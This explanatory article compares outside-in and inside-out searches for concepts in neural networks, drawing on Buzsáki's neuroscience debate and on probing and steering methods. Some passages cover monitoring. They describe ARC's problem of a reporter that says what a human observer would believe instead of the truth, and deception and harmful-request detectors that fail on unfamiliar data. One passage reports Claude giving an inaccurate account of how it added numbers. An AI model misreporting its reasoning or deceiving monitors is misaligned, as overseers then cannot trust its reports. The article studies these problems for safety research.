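# Inside-out versus outside-in discovery of concepts in neural networks

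## What are the two ways of looking for concepts in a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Engineers design the training procedure but not the calculations. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings until the outputs are good, but it doesn't give anyone a description of how the network produces them. Interpretability research tries to provide that description. Much of this research is a search for concepts, in which researchers look inside the network for whatever represents whether a sentence is in French, a film review is favourable or a request is dangerous.

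In an outside-in search, researchers start from a category they already have and look for something in the network that corresponds to it. In an inside-out search, they let an algorithm find structure in the network's internal numbers, then work out what it corresponds to. The contrast comes from neuroscience, where Buzsáki (2020), in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, criticised the habit of taking terms from philosophy and psychology and then looking for them in the brain.

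### Activations and directions

A network calculates in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. The list a layer produces for one piece of input is called an activation. A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of three marks a point in a room. An activation in a language model has thousands of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Distances and angles in that space work much as they do in a room.

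A direction is an arrow in that space. In a made-up network whose activations have only three entries, the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) might stand for "mountain peak". Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results measures how far an activation extends along that direction. An input with the activation (2, 1, 3) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, and an input with the activation (1, 5, −0.5) scores 0.2. Researchers would read the first input as strongly about mountain peaks and the second as hardly about them. The concept lies in a combination of entries rather than in any single one. One activation can also score high on many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, with directions for "tallness", "symmetry" and "peak".

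The idea that networks store concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its popularity partly to a 2013 discovery about the lists of numbers that language models assign to words. Subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", so roughly the same direction separates the male word from the female word in both pairs. This pattern doesn't always hold. One well-known set of these lists solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

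Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published a more recent example in 2026. Its researchers had found directions in Claude's activations that they associated with emotions. They then wrote prompts in which a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice, varying only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the activation just before Claude's reply extended further along the "afraid" direction and less far along the "calm" direction.

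Finding such a direction does not settle what it represents. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the emotion research with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Averages of these lists reproduced much of the evidence that a network represents emotion concepts. This worked even for stories that never name the emotion, because a story about a desperate man contains many words that tend to occur near "desperate". The Tylenol prompts are harder to explain this way because they differ only in a number.

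Lee and colleagues distinguish two versions of the hypothesis that concepts are directions. In the strong version, every concept a network uses is a direction; in the weak version, some are. The strong version is false for at least some networks, because several language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version has plenty of support, but it is so loose that hardly any result could count against it. The hypothesis is best treated as a working assumption that is often useful.

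### Roles for components, or components for roles

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profit groups, describes two approaches. One "identifies the roles of network components", and the other "identifies network components for given roles".

The outside-in approach, which Sharkey and colleagues call concept-based interpretability, starts with a role and looks for the components that fill it. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model detects when a request is harmful. They collect requests labeled harmful or harmless, run the model on them, and look for a direction that separates the two groups of activations, usually by training a simple classifier called a probe. They know from the start what the direction is supposed to mean, and they can score it against their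 labels. But as Sharkey and colleagues point out, a probe can only find a concept that somebody has already thought of and can define well enough to build a good set of examples.

The inside-out approach, which the review calls reverse engineering, is to find roles for a network's components. Researchers first break the network into parts, then propose a description of what each part does, then test the description. Individual artificial neurons, though the obvious choice, make poor parts because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. So researchers run the network on a large body of unlabelled text, record the activations, and use an algorithm (most often a small additional network called a sparse autoencoder) to split them into recurring components. They then look at the inputs on which a component is active and suggest what it might be for. A good description should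 let researchers predict something new, such as how the output changes when they remove the component.

Projects often mix the two. In one common kind of study, researchers start from the outside, with a task they have defined in human terms, and then explain how the network performs it using components that an algorithm found inside the network.

### Why a mismatch of categories matters

An ontology here is the set of categories into which a person, a theory or a network divides its subject matter. Ontologies differ even between people. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) mention in *Xeno-Interpretability* that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, where English has one. An English speaker looking for "the word for blue" in Russian might find only one of the two words, or find both and not know which to choose.

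The stakes are higher with AI systems because people want to use what they find as a safety monitor. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has built a research problem around the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Its report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) describes a hypothetical network that predicts what a security camera will show in a room with a diamond in it. A second program, the reporter, reads the network's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Training could produce a reporter that translates the network's own categories into human ones, or one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers on every example that people can label correctly, so good training results don't show which one was produced. The owner most needs the truth when a thief has tampered with the camera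 so well that no viewer would notice, and in that case the two reporters disagree.

The more the network's ontology differs from the human one, the more complicated honest translation becomes, and the more likely training is to produce the other reporter. ARC's simplest example is a network that represents atoms where people think of solid objects, though ARC considers that case unlikely. It worries more about mismatches in which the network's categories are neither finer nor coarser than human ones, and a person might not recognise them as categories.

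Existing monitors have a milder form of this problem. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of deception inside a mid-sized language model, Gemma 2 9B, on ten collections of honest and deceptive responses. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. A standard detector averaged 0.689, and the best single detector they could select reached 0.721. When they picked the most suitable detector for each collection from a set aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, the average rose to 0.797. That average is an upper bound, because they picked the detectors after seeing the scores. On one collection, in which the model contradicts facts it knows, the standard detector scored 0.374, worse than guessing.

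Yet detectors that the researchers trained separately on each collection were nearly perfect on nine of the ten. The activations held enough information to sort the responses in each collection, but no single direction worked for all of them. One would expect this result if the network represents what people call "deception" as several categories, but also if each collection has quirks that a detector can exploit.

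The second explanation is credible. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied detectors of harmful requests that were over 98% accurate on familiar kinds of data. On an unfamiliar set of harmful requests, their accuracy fell to between zero and about 30%. The researchers then rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same phrasing, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread, and the detectors still flagged most of them. The detectors were responding to sentence patterns and alarming words. A monitor can therefore fail on new inputs because it never found the right category, even when the network has it.

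### Do networks divide the world differently from people?

Sharkey and colleagues give several reasons to expect networks to use concepts that people don't. Networks and people practise different tasks. A model one hundredth the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, outperforms people at guessing the next fragment of a text. Some networks predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do, so there is no human method for them to share. Even where both can do a task, their methods may differ. A small network that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) did it by combining waves, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

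Language models also do arithmetic in unexpected ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found that three mid-sized models arrange numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead describes carrying the one, as taught in school, so a model's own account of its reasoning is a poor guide to the categories it uses.

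Later work challenges one of the review's examples. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that image networks rely on texture more than people do, recognising an elephant by its hide. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of visual information at a time. An older network kept 80% of its accuracy without texture. When they scrambled small-scale shape, it kept only 28%, compared with 65% for a newer network and 76% for people. The older network did differ from people, but in its reliance on small-scale shape rather than on texture, as researchers had believed for years, and better training had removed most of that difference.

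There are also reasons to expect models' concepts to overlap with human ones, especially in language models, which learn from text that people wrote. Pierucci and colleagues, who argue that models may hold categories for which no human concept exists, accept that training should produce a lot of overlap. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared human categories with the groupings in more than 40 language models and found that the groups broadly matched, but their internal structure did not. The fit is worse for abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of property, such as emotional or social ones, that people and models connect with each concept. The best of 21 models correlated with people at about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. However, that experiment measured what models write, which gives little direct evidence about their activations.

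Some researchers suspect that as networks become more capable, they converge on the same way of representing the world. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Plato to Aristotle* that it is still an open question whether the overall structure of these representations converges. Even if networks do converge, Pierucci and colleagues observe that two networks could agree on a distinction that no person has a concept for. Present evidence suggests that a language model's concepts overlap heavily with ours, but nobody knows how many of them we lack.

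### Three places where people can enter

Whether an inside-out search escapes human categories depends on who makes three separate choices: the categories, the method's assumptions and the words.

In an outside-in search, people choose the categories before they look. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this has skewed the whole record of what interpretability has found. Researchers search for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal and find them, so the inside of a network comes to look reassuringly familiar. An inside-out search has an advantage here because researchers don't give the algorithm a list of concepts.

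Somebody still has to tell the algorithm what counts as a component. Sharkey and colleagues note that the most popular inside-out methods assume that concepts are directions and that only a few are active at a time. People chose these assumptions partly for convenience. A method that looks for single directions will not show that a network represents the weekdays as a circle. The components also depend on which texts the researchers ran through the network.

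Inside-out methods also rely on a person or a language model to name the numbered components that an algorithm produces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a "borzoi detector" and warns that such names may reflect subjective human choices. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) makes a similar point about work at Anthropic in which researchers sorted components by hand into larger groups before they could make sense of them. Pierucci and colleagues add that researchers commonly judge inside-out methods by whether their results can be labeled coherently. If researchers keep the algorithms whose components are easiest to name, human vocabulary shapes the components as well as their labels.

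## What did Buzsáki argue about the brain, and what did his critics reply?

György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist at New York University, has spent his career studying the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. In 2001 a prominent journal invited him to write a review. He wrote a critique of his own field's vocabulary, and the journal rejected it a month later. Nearly two decades later he resubmitted the old text as an experiment, and three of the four referees recommended publishing it with minor revisions. It appeared in 2020 with a new preface. He had already expanded the argument into a book, *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019).

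### The words came before the brain

Buzsáki objects to the order in which researchers work. They treat an inherited word, such as "attention" or "imagination", as the independent variable, the thing they vary in the experiment, and look for whatever in the brain changes with it. People coined most of these words long before anyone could record from a neuron, so there is little reason to expect a separate brain mechanism behind each one. Buzsáki wanted researchers to start instead from a pattern in the brain and then work out which description of behaviour fits it.

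Buzsáki illustrates the problem with an imaginary search for the brain sites of "greediness". Suppose volunteers follow instructions meant to make them greedy, and activity changes in three regions of their brains. The researchers control for changes caused by a faster heartbeat or altered breathing, and check whether the three regions are only passing on activity that began elsewhere. Another laboratory can still object that the task measured avarice, selfishness or stinginess. Neither the data nor further controls can settle the dispute, because nobody agreed beforehand what "greed" covers. The word may not even refer to the same behaviour in another language.

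A standard map divides the human cortex into 52 areas, but philosophers and psychologists have proposed an almost unlimited number of functions for them. To fix this mismatch, Buzsáki considers mapping every behavioural term onto the brain, in a project at least as large as the human genome project, and then merging the terms that map to the same place. He doubts that this would be the best use of limited resources.

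### Fifty years of names for one rhythm

Researchers who start from the brain can still end up using the old psychological terms, as Buzsáki knew from his own work. The rat hippocampus produces a regular electrical wave, the theta rhythm, at roughly 8 to 12 cycles a second. The pattern is physically well defined, but researchers disagreed about its function. Endre Grastyán, Buzsáki's mentor, worked with cats and linked theta to the orienting response, in which an animal turns towards something new. Others proposed attention, perception or working memory. Cornelius Vanderwolf, who worked with rats, said that theta accompanied voluntary movement, which textbooks class with the brain's outputs rather than its inputs.

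Buzsáki set out to refute Vanderwolf by finding theta in animals that were not moving. Each time he or others tried, they were told that the animal was planning to move. Nobody could explain planning in terms of neurons, so the argument could go no further. After fifty years and hundreds of experiments, researchers still had no widely accepted term for the behaviour that goes with theta. They had started with structure in the brain and got stuck when they tried to name it. Interpretability researchers are at the same stage when they label the components an algorithm has found.

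Buzsáki found that most of the rival names for theta describe preparatory behaviour. Theta is absent when an animal eats, drinks, grooms or sits still. The rhythm may therefore accompany a broad class of behaviours rather than something described by a single psychological term.

He later described using this in a 2020 debate, since re-released as Brain Inspired's *György Buzsáki and David Poeppel (Archive BI 84)* (2026). As a student he had argued endlessly about animals that press a lever or approach a loudspeaker when food is on its way, and whether they are preparing to eat or already treating the lever as food. He put an electrode in the hippocampus, saw theta every time, and concluded within an hour that they were preparing. The electrode sorted the behaviours into preparatory and consummatory, but those two classes were old, and the essay itself cites a 1906 book for them.

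### How much does a name miss?

Buzsáki thought such disputes lasted because nobody could measure how wrong a name was. Laboratories accepted a name if other laboratories got similar results, but many laboratories can make the same mistake. He wanted a measure that did not depend on anyone's definition of the behaviour.

His proposal is to predict the firing of one neuron in two ways. One prediction uses behaviour, such as the rat's position. The other uses the activity of many other neurons recorded at the same time. If position predicts the firing almost as well as the other neurons do, then "position" captures nearly everything the neuron responds to. If the other neurons do much better, the firing also depends on something that "position" leaves out, perhaps a smell or a past experience. The gap is the error:

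error of a name = accuracy of the prediction from other neurons − accuracy of the prediction from the named behaviour

For example, if the other neurons accounted for 80% of the variation in a cell's firing and position accounted for 50%, the error would be 30 percentage points. Researchers can repeat this for every recorded cell to get an error for the whole group.

The measure shows how large the gap is but not what accounts for it. If researchers record too few neurons, the prediction from inside the brain will be weak, and a poor name will look better than it is. Neurons' activity may also rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to any particular behaviour, which would make the name look worse. Buzsáki offered the measure as a direction for research and said that working out the details would take substantial resources. Still, it would provide something the theta debate never had,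 a number that could show one name to be worse than another.

### Two experiments that began with the neurons

Many neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire only when the rat is in a particular spot. Researchers call them place cells, and a leading theory held that landmarks and other outside cues drive their firing. Pastalkova, Buzsáki and two colleagues tested that theory in *Internally Generated Cell Assembly Sequences in the Rat Hippocampus* (2008). They trained rats to alternate between the left and right arms of a maze and to run in a wheel for 10 or 20 seconds between trips. A rat running in a wheel stays in one place, so if the surroundings control the cells, the few cells for that spot should fire the whole time and the others should stay quiet. If the brain itself generates a sequence of activity, the active cells should keep changing.

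When a rat ran in a wheel during a memory task, its neurons fired one after another for about a second each, much as they did when it ran through the maze. The order depended on which arm of the maze the rat was about to choose, and it predicted mistakes as well as correct choices. Consistent sequences rarely appeared when rats ran in a wheel with nothing to remember, so running alone does not explain them. The name "place cell" looked too narrow, and Buzsáki suggested in Scientific American's *How the Brain ‘Constructs’ the Outside World* that the neurons could equally be called memory cells or planning cells, depending on the circumstances.

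Other experiments complicate this result. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, a review, describes earlier work in which a few cells fired for as long as the rat ran in the wheel. Those cells weakened or fell silent when the experimenters turned the apparatus by 90 degrees, as place cells might. *Time cell sequences during delay intervals are not dependent on brain state* reports a search for cells whose firing during a delay depended on the rat's next turn. Between 4.7% and 5.7% of cells passed a test that 5% would pass by chance, whether or not the rats had to keep running. It is therefore doubtful that the sequences generally encode the rat's plan.

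Pastalkova and Buzsáki had two theories in mind before they began. Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, went further and left behaviour out of the first stage of their analysis. They recorded several hundred neurons at a time in mice running back and forth along a track for water. They treated the neurons' activity at each moment as a point in a high-dimensional space, like an activation in an artificial network. An algorithm with no information about where the mice were or what they were doing then reduced the points to a few dimensions while keeping neighbouring points close together.

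The points from the hippocampus fell into five clusters, and the brain's activity moved through them in a regular cycle. The researchers then compared the clusters with recordings of the mice's behaviour. Two clusters matched drinking at the left and right ends of the track, and two matched turning at each end. The fifth split into running left and running right. Within each running cluster the points lay along a line, and a point's place on the line corresponded to the mouse's position on the track. The algorithm could not determine which end of the line was which end of the track, so the researchers had to supply that.

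Rubin and colleagues repeated the analysis in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region with no agreed main variable. There, drinking at the left and right ends fell into the same cluster. During a run, the neurons tracked how far the mouse had come since it set off, in either direction. They called this previously unreported variable the "trajectory phase". It explained 67% of the variation in activity, compared with 48% for time and 40% for speed and acceleration combined. An experimenter who looked only for position would have found cells that fire at one spot on the way out and at the mirror-image spot on the way back.

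This is the sort of discovery Buzsáki had hoped for, but people's choices still shaped it. They chose the track and the algorithm, and the choice of algorithm mattered, because the clusters did not appear when they tried a standard linear method on the hippocampus. They also named the clusters with ordinary words such as "drinking" and "turning". Trajectory phase was new, but it can be explained in one short sentence. The experiment shows that a search can find a variable nobody was looking for, but a mouse on a straight track is a weak test of whether a search can find one that people would struggle to describe.

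### Advice on method and a theory of the brain

Buzsáki uses "inside-out" both for advice on how to study brains and for a theory of how they work. The advice is to start from patterns in the brain and use them to decide which psychological terms to keep. The theory is that the brain constantly produces a vast repertoire of activity patterns, most of them meaningless at first, rather than starting as a blank slate that experience fills. A pattern gains meaning when the action it leads to proves useful. His example in Scientific American is a baby who babbles "te-te". A parent hands over a teddy bear, and the sound comes to mean the toy. On this view, learning is mostly matching patterns the brain already has to events in the world.

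Buzsáki contrasts the brain with artificial neural networks, which usually start training with random settings. He describes this as an outside-in, blank-slate design, and in the 2020 debate he said that virtually all AI rests on the blank-slate idea.

Researchers who use dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, therefore take only Buzsáki's advice, which is to look for structure before choosing categories. They can do this whether the structure was there from the start or came from training. Buzsáki did not himself apply the advice to artificial networks. That application does not depend on his theory of the brain, and evidence for the theory does not support it. His main critics find the theory attractive but reject the advice.

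### The critics' reply

*Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* (Poeppel and Adolfi, 2020) is a reply that the journal published alongside Buzsáki's essay. David Poeppel, who studies language and the brain, and Federico Adolfi agree with Buzsáki that much research linking brain and behaviour is bad. They object to his ranking of evidence, which treats a category as real once neural evidence supports it but as suspect if the only support is behavioural.

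Poeppel and Adolfi think Buzsáki chose an easy target. "Greed" is an everyday word, and good psychologists refine everyday words before using them. People who study speech, for example, have broken "understanding a sentence" down into smaller parts such as phonemes and syllables. The evidence for those parts comes from comparisons between languages, children's learning and brain injuries, as well as from recordings. Poeppel and Adolfi want to match psychology's list of parts with neurobiology's, and either list may have to change. Physics and chemistry were joined about a century ago, only after physicists had revised some of their own concepts.

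The neuroscientist Paul Cisek challenged this view in the debate. He cited an estimate that about 80% of today's psychological terms already existed around 1800, and asked whether they had lasted because they were good or because people were used to them. Poeppel answered that scientists had broken the old concepts into parts, even if the words remained, and that psychology's list of parts is a set of hypotheses. He also asked why anyone should trust the neuroscientists' list. The single neuron might turn out to be the wrong unit, as it often is in artificial networks.

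The two sides also disagree about the history of genetics. In his book, Buzsáki points out that biologists once used a life force, "élan vital", to explain how a seed becomes a tree, and dropped the idea after the discovery of DNA. He counts this as a success for working from the inside. Poeppel and Adolfi reply that the old idea was partly right, since something inside the seed did have to drive its growth. Biologists also worked out the main principles of heredity from outward evidence, long before they knew what a gene was made of.

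Their next example is the barn owl, which can locate sounds in the dark by hearing alone. A researcher can start from that ability and ask how the brain does it. A researcher who started from the inside would instead note that certain neurons receive signals along fibres of systematically varying length, with varying delays between the two ears, and ask what this arrangement is for. Poeppel and Adolfi doubt that anyone would have measured the fibres and delays so precisely without already having some idea of what they were for.

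Buzsáki's critics argue that his own explanations follow the same pattern, which they call the "implementation sandwich". A psychological idea comes first, then a description of neurons, then a more detailed psychological idea. In one passage of his book, he introduces a "good-enough" brain, describes its fast and strongly connected neurons, and concludes that it judges events quickly but not very precisely.

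A larger example is his work on sharp-wave ripples, bursts of hippocampal activity that last about a tenth of a second. He describes their physical properties first and in detail, which Poeppel and Adolfi accept as partly inside-out. But when he explains what the ripples do, he writes about searching memories and predicting outcomes, ideas he did not get from the timing of the ripples. In the debate, the neuroscientist John Krakauer challenged him to restate one of his sentences, about toolmakers imagining a tool before they make it, in terms of neurons and circuits alone, but Buzsáki did not attempt it.

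Poeppel and Adolfi give a general account of why this keeps happening. Buzsáki describes science as the testing and rejection of null hypotheses, and he asks what a null hypothesis about the mind could be. Poeppel and Adolfi think scientists mostly practise abduction, which means combining observations with background knowledge to produce several candidate explanations and then choosing the best. On that account, it is legitimate to use psychological ideas to interpret a recording, and someone who claims to have derived a function from neurons alone has to explain where the candidate explanations came from.

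In the debate Buzsáki conceded much of this. He said that researchers always go in with ideas, that he had never believed in building a mind up from its smallest elements, and that the old essay may have given the wrong impression. But he still maintained that when a psychological category and a brain mechanism conflict, scientists should go by the mechanism. Memory, planning and imagination have separate textbook chapters and separate groups of researchers, but they seem to rely on the same brain structures, so he thinks scientists may one day treat them as one thing. Poeppel wants evidence from behaviour to count equally when a category and a mechanism conflict.

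### A chip whose workings are known

Poeppel and Adolfi's reply also draws on *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Jonas and Kording had a complete simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors and could record all of them while it started up three video games. Because engineers understand this chip completely, Jonas and Kording could check their results against a known explanation.

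Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time from a simulated microprocessor that ran three video games. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 others made no difference. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. Those transistors belong to simple circuits, such as the ones that add numbers, which that game happened to need when the others did not, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". A few other transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of them was directly related to setting it.

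Jonas and Kording also tried a method that starts from the structure of the data. An algorithm finds six underlying signals without labels and describes the activity of all the transistors as combinations of them, which makes the method a relative of dictionary learning. One signal followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of how the chip works, but they gave little idea of how it fetches an instruction, carries it out and stores the result, which is what engineering students learn.

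Poeppel and Adolfi count the study against inside-out research, and it does show that complete access to a system need not bring understanding. The same concern applies to AI, where researchers can record every number inside an artificial network. But the study is at least as strong evidence against the outside-in approach. Jonas and Kording found the Donkey Kong transistor by choosing a human category, the game, and searching for the parts responsible. The method without labels at least recovered signals that the chip uses, although they had to compare these with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew in order to recognise them. They also note that the chip was only starting up, so much of what it can do never appeared in the data, and that their method could find only linear relationships.

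### The same argument applied to AI

Four years after the exchange, Poeppel and Adolfi joined two colleagues to apply their argument to artificial networks in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024). The paper criticises the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's proposal to study models "without a priori theories". Olah plans to reverse engineer a network by working upwards from its smallest meaningful parts to the behaviour of the whole.

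Vilas and colleagues reply that such researchers do have theories but haven't stated them. They decide which parts to examine, which inputs to vary and which changes in behaviour count as a response. Automated methods depend on the same kinds of decisions, such as whether to treat single neurons or directions as the meaningful parts. Bottom-up researchers also tend to begin with small networks and easy problems because their tools work there, but those tools may not work on large models.

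They also criticize outside-in work. Several studies had located the layers of a language model that carry a fact, such as which city is the capital of France. Later work found that changing those layers did not reliably change the fact as researchers had expected. This suggests that knowing which layers carry a fact is far from knowing how the model uses it.

Their remedy is to work on several levels at once. Researchers define the ability exactly, propose a series of steps that could produce it, identify the basic operations those steps need, and look for parts of the network that could perform them. A finding at any level can force a change at the others. They also want tests that an explanation would probably fail if the mechanism it proposes did not exist.

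This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to have no theory. It applies less to researchers who admit making assumptions about method and claim only to have postponed choosing the categories. Buzsáki is one of them, at least since the 2020 debate, although Vilas and colleagues cite his essay as an example of a radical bottom-up approach.

### What is left of each position

The critics were right that researchers start with assumptions, and neither side now defends a search without them. Abduction also describes what researchers do better than Buzsáki's picture of rejected null hypotheses. But this does not show that researchers can only find the ideas they bring to a search. Rubin and colleagues started with a track, an algorithm and a few words for what mice do, and they found a variable they had not started with.

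Buzsáki is also right to warn about inherited words. The long use of a word is not evidence that a matching mechanism exists. Finding a part that responds when the word applies is not evidence either, as the Donkey Kong transistor shows. He is also right to demand a measure of error. Poeppel and Adolfi do not dispute this demand, and it applies to their phonemes and syllables as much as to greed.

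Buzsáki and his critics still disagree about how much weight to give evidence from inside the system when it conflicts with evidence from behaviour. The most instructive case is research on speech, which Buzsáki and Poeppel each claimed for his own side. Buzsáki and others had mapped the brain's rhythms without any thought of language. Poeppel and others knew that a listener has to divide a continuous stream of sound into pieces about the size of a syllable, and they proposed that the rhythms do this. Buzsáki said that the rhythms gave the linguists' theory stronger support. Poeppel said that nobody would have seen what the rhythms were useful for without knowing the problem. He also pointed to evidence that involved no brain recordings. Speech becomes unintelligible when experimenters remove the cues that mark out its pieces, and intelligible again when they put rhythmic markers back.

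## How does a search for a chosen concept work, and what can it miss?

The word-first search that Buzsáki criticised is easy to do in an artificial network, where every activation is available. Researchers usually do it by training a probe or computing a contrastive direction. People make choices at almost every step of both methods.

### Training a probe

Suppose researchers want to find rudeness in a language model. They collect a few thousand messages and label each one rude or polite, using a rule that Sharkey and colleagues call a labelling function. Whoever writes the rule introduces a human category by deciding whether sarcasm is rude and by treating rudeness as yes-or-no rather than a matter of degree.

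The researchers then run the model on each message and record an activation. They have to choose which one, because the model produces a separate activation at every layer and for every fragment of text. Next they fit a logistic regression, which gives each entry of the activation a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · a + b

probability of "rude" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here a is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and w · a is calculated as in the mountain-peak example. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The weights w form a direction in activation space, which the researchers name after the label they started with.

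Finally, researchers test the probe on messages they held back from training. High accuracy shows that the probe has not just memorised its examples. But the held-back messages usually come from the same collection and are labelled by the same rule, so anything that happens to accompany rudeness in the training messages will accompany it in the held-back ones too.

### Contrastive directions

A contrastive direction needs no classifier. Researchers average the activations on examples that have the concept, average those on examples that lack it, and subtract:

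direction = mean of a over rude examples − mean of a over polite examples

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the concepts that researchers have searched for this way, from "weddings" to personas such as "evil". The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software package for this work, allows negative examples that are either opposite to the concept or unrelated to it. Subtracting polite examples from rude ones may give a different direction than subtracting neutral examples.

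Researchers often write the examples in pairs, such as a rude and a polite version of the same request, and average the differences within pairs. An earlier technique used a single pair of prompts, which *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) criticised as unreliable across behaviours and prompts. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting one group's average from the other's, so pairing helps only because whatever the two versions share cancels out. Any differences the researchers didn't intend remain in the result along with the intended one.

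### A direction the network does not store

Suppose a network stores hostility on one axis and informality on another, with no separate variable for rudeness. Each activation is a pair, (hostility, informality). Researchers take rude messages from online arguments, which are hostile and full of slang, so the activations lie at (1, 1). They take polite messages from business letters, where the activations lie at (0, 0). The contrastive direction is (1, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1). A probe trained on the same messages would also weight both axes equally, since nothing in the examples favours either, and it would classify every held-out message correctly.

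The researchers now have a "rudeness direction" that works perfectly on their data, although the network does not store rudeness as one variable. The direction fails on other messages. A cold, formal insult at (1, 0) and a slangy birthday greeting at (0, 1) both score 1, halfway between the polite messages at 0 and the rude ones at 2. Adding the direction to the network's activations would make its writing both more hostile and more slangy.

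Now suppose the researchers match the two groups for informality, so that half of each group is formal. The rude messages lie at (1, 0) and (1, 1) and average (1, 0.5). The polite ones lie at (0, 0) and (0, 1) and average (0, 0.5). The difference between the averages is (1, 0), which reflects only hostility, so the insult now scores 1 and the greeting 0.

But the researchers had to suspect informality before they could match for it. The result also doesn't settle what rudeness is. Someone who thinks using slang at a funeral is rude means more by "rude" than hostility, and the activations can't show that they are wrong.

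Real directions mix concepts in the same way. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an "age" direction computed from prompts about young women and old men. Moving a picture along it changed the person's sex as well as their age. *ICON decomposition* (2026) discusses a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The beard and necktie directions were nearly the same, and moving a picture towards "necktie" also added facial hair. The standard remedy is to balance the examples, but *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that differences in topic, style or length can remain after balancing.

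The invented network also made the search easier because its two axes are perpendicular. Directions in real networks often aren't, and then changing one concept also changes the other, even if the examples are perfect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from static word vectors, where "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse".

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains that when the directions for two concepts overlap, the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the best one for changing it. Suppose hostility moves an activation by (1, 0) and informality moves it by (1, 1). To make a message more hostile, researchers should add (1, 0). But if they use (1, 0) to detect hostility, informal messages will also score 1. The direction (1, −1) detects hostility properly, giving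 1 for hostility and 0 for informality. A probe and a contrastive direction for the same concept can therefore differ even when both are correct.

### Is the information in the network or in the probe?

A powerful enough classifier can learn almost any labelling, so its accuracy may owe more to the probe than to the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that became standard. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined:

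selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on a control task with random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one's score on the control task showed that it could have memorised most of its answers.

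*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that activations can't contain random tags, since they carry the word's identity, which determines its tag. Researchers still adapt random-label controls, however. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Transplants from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

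### Present but perhaps not used

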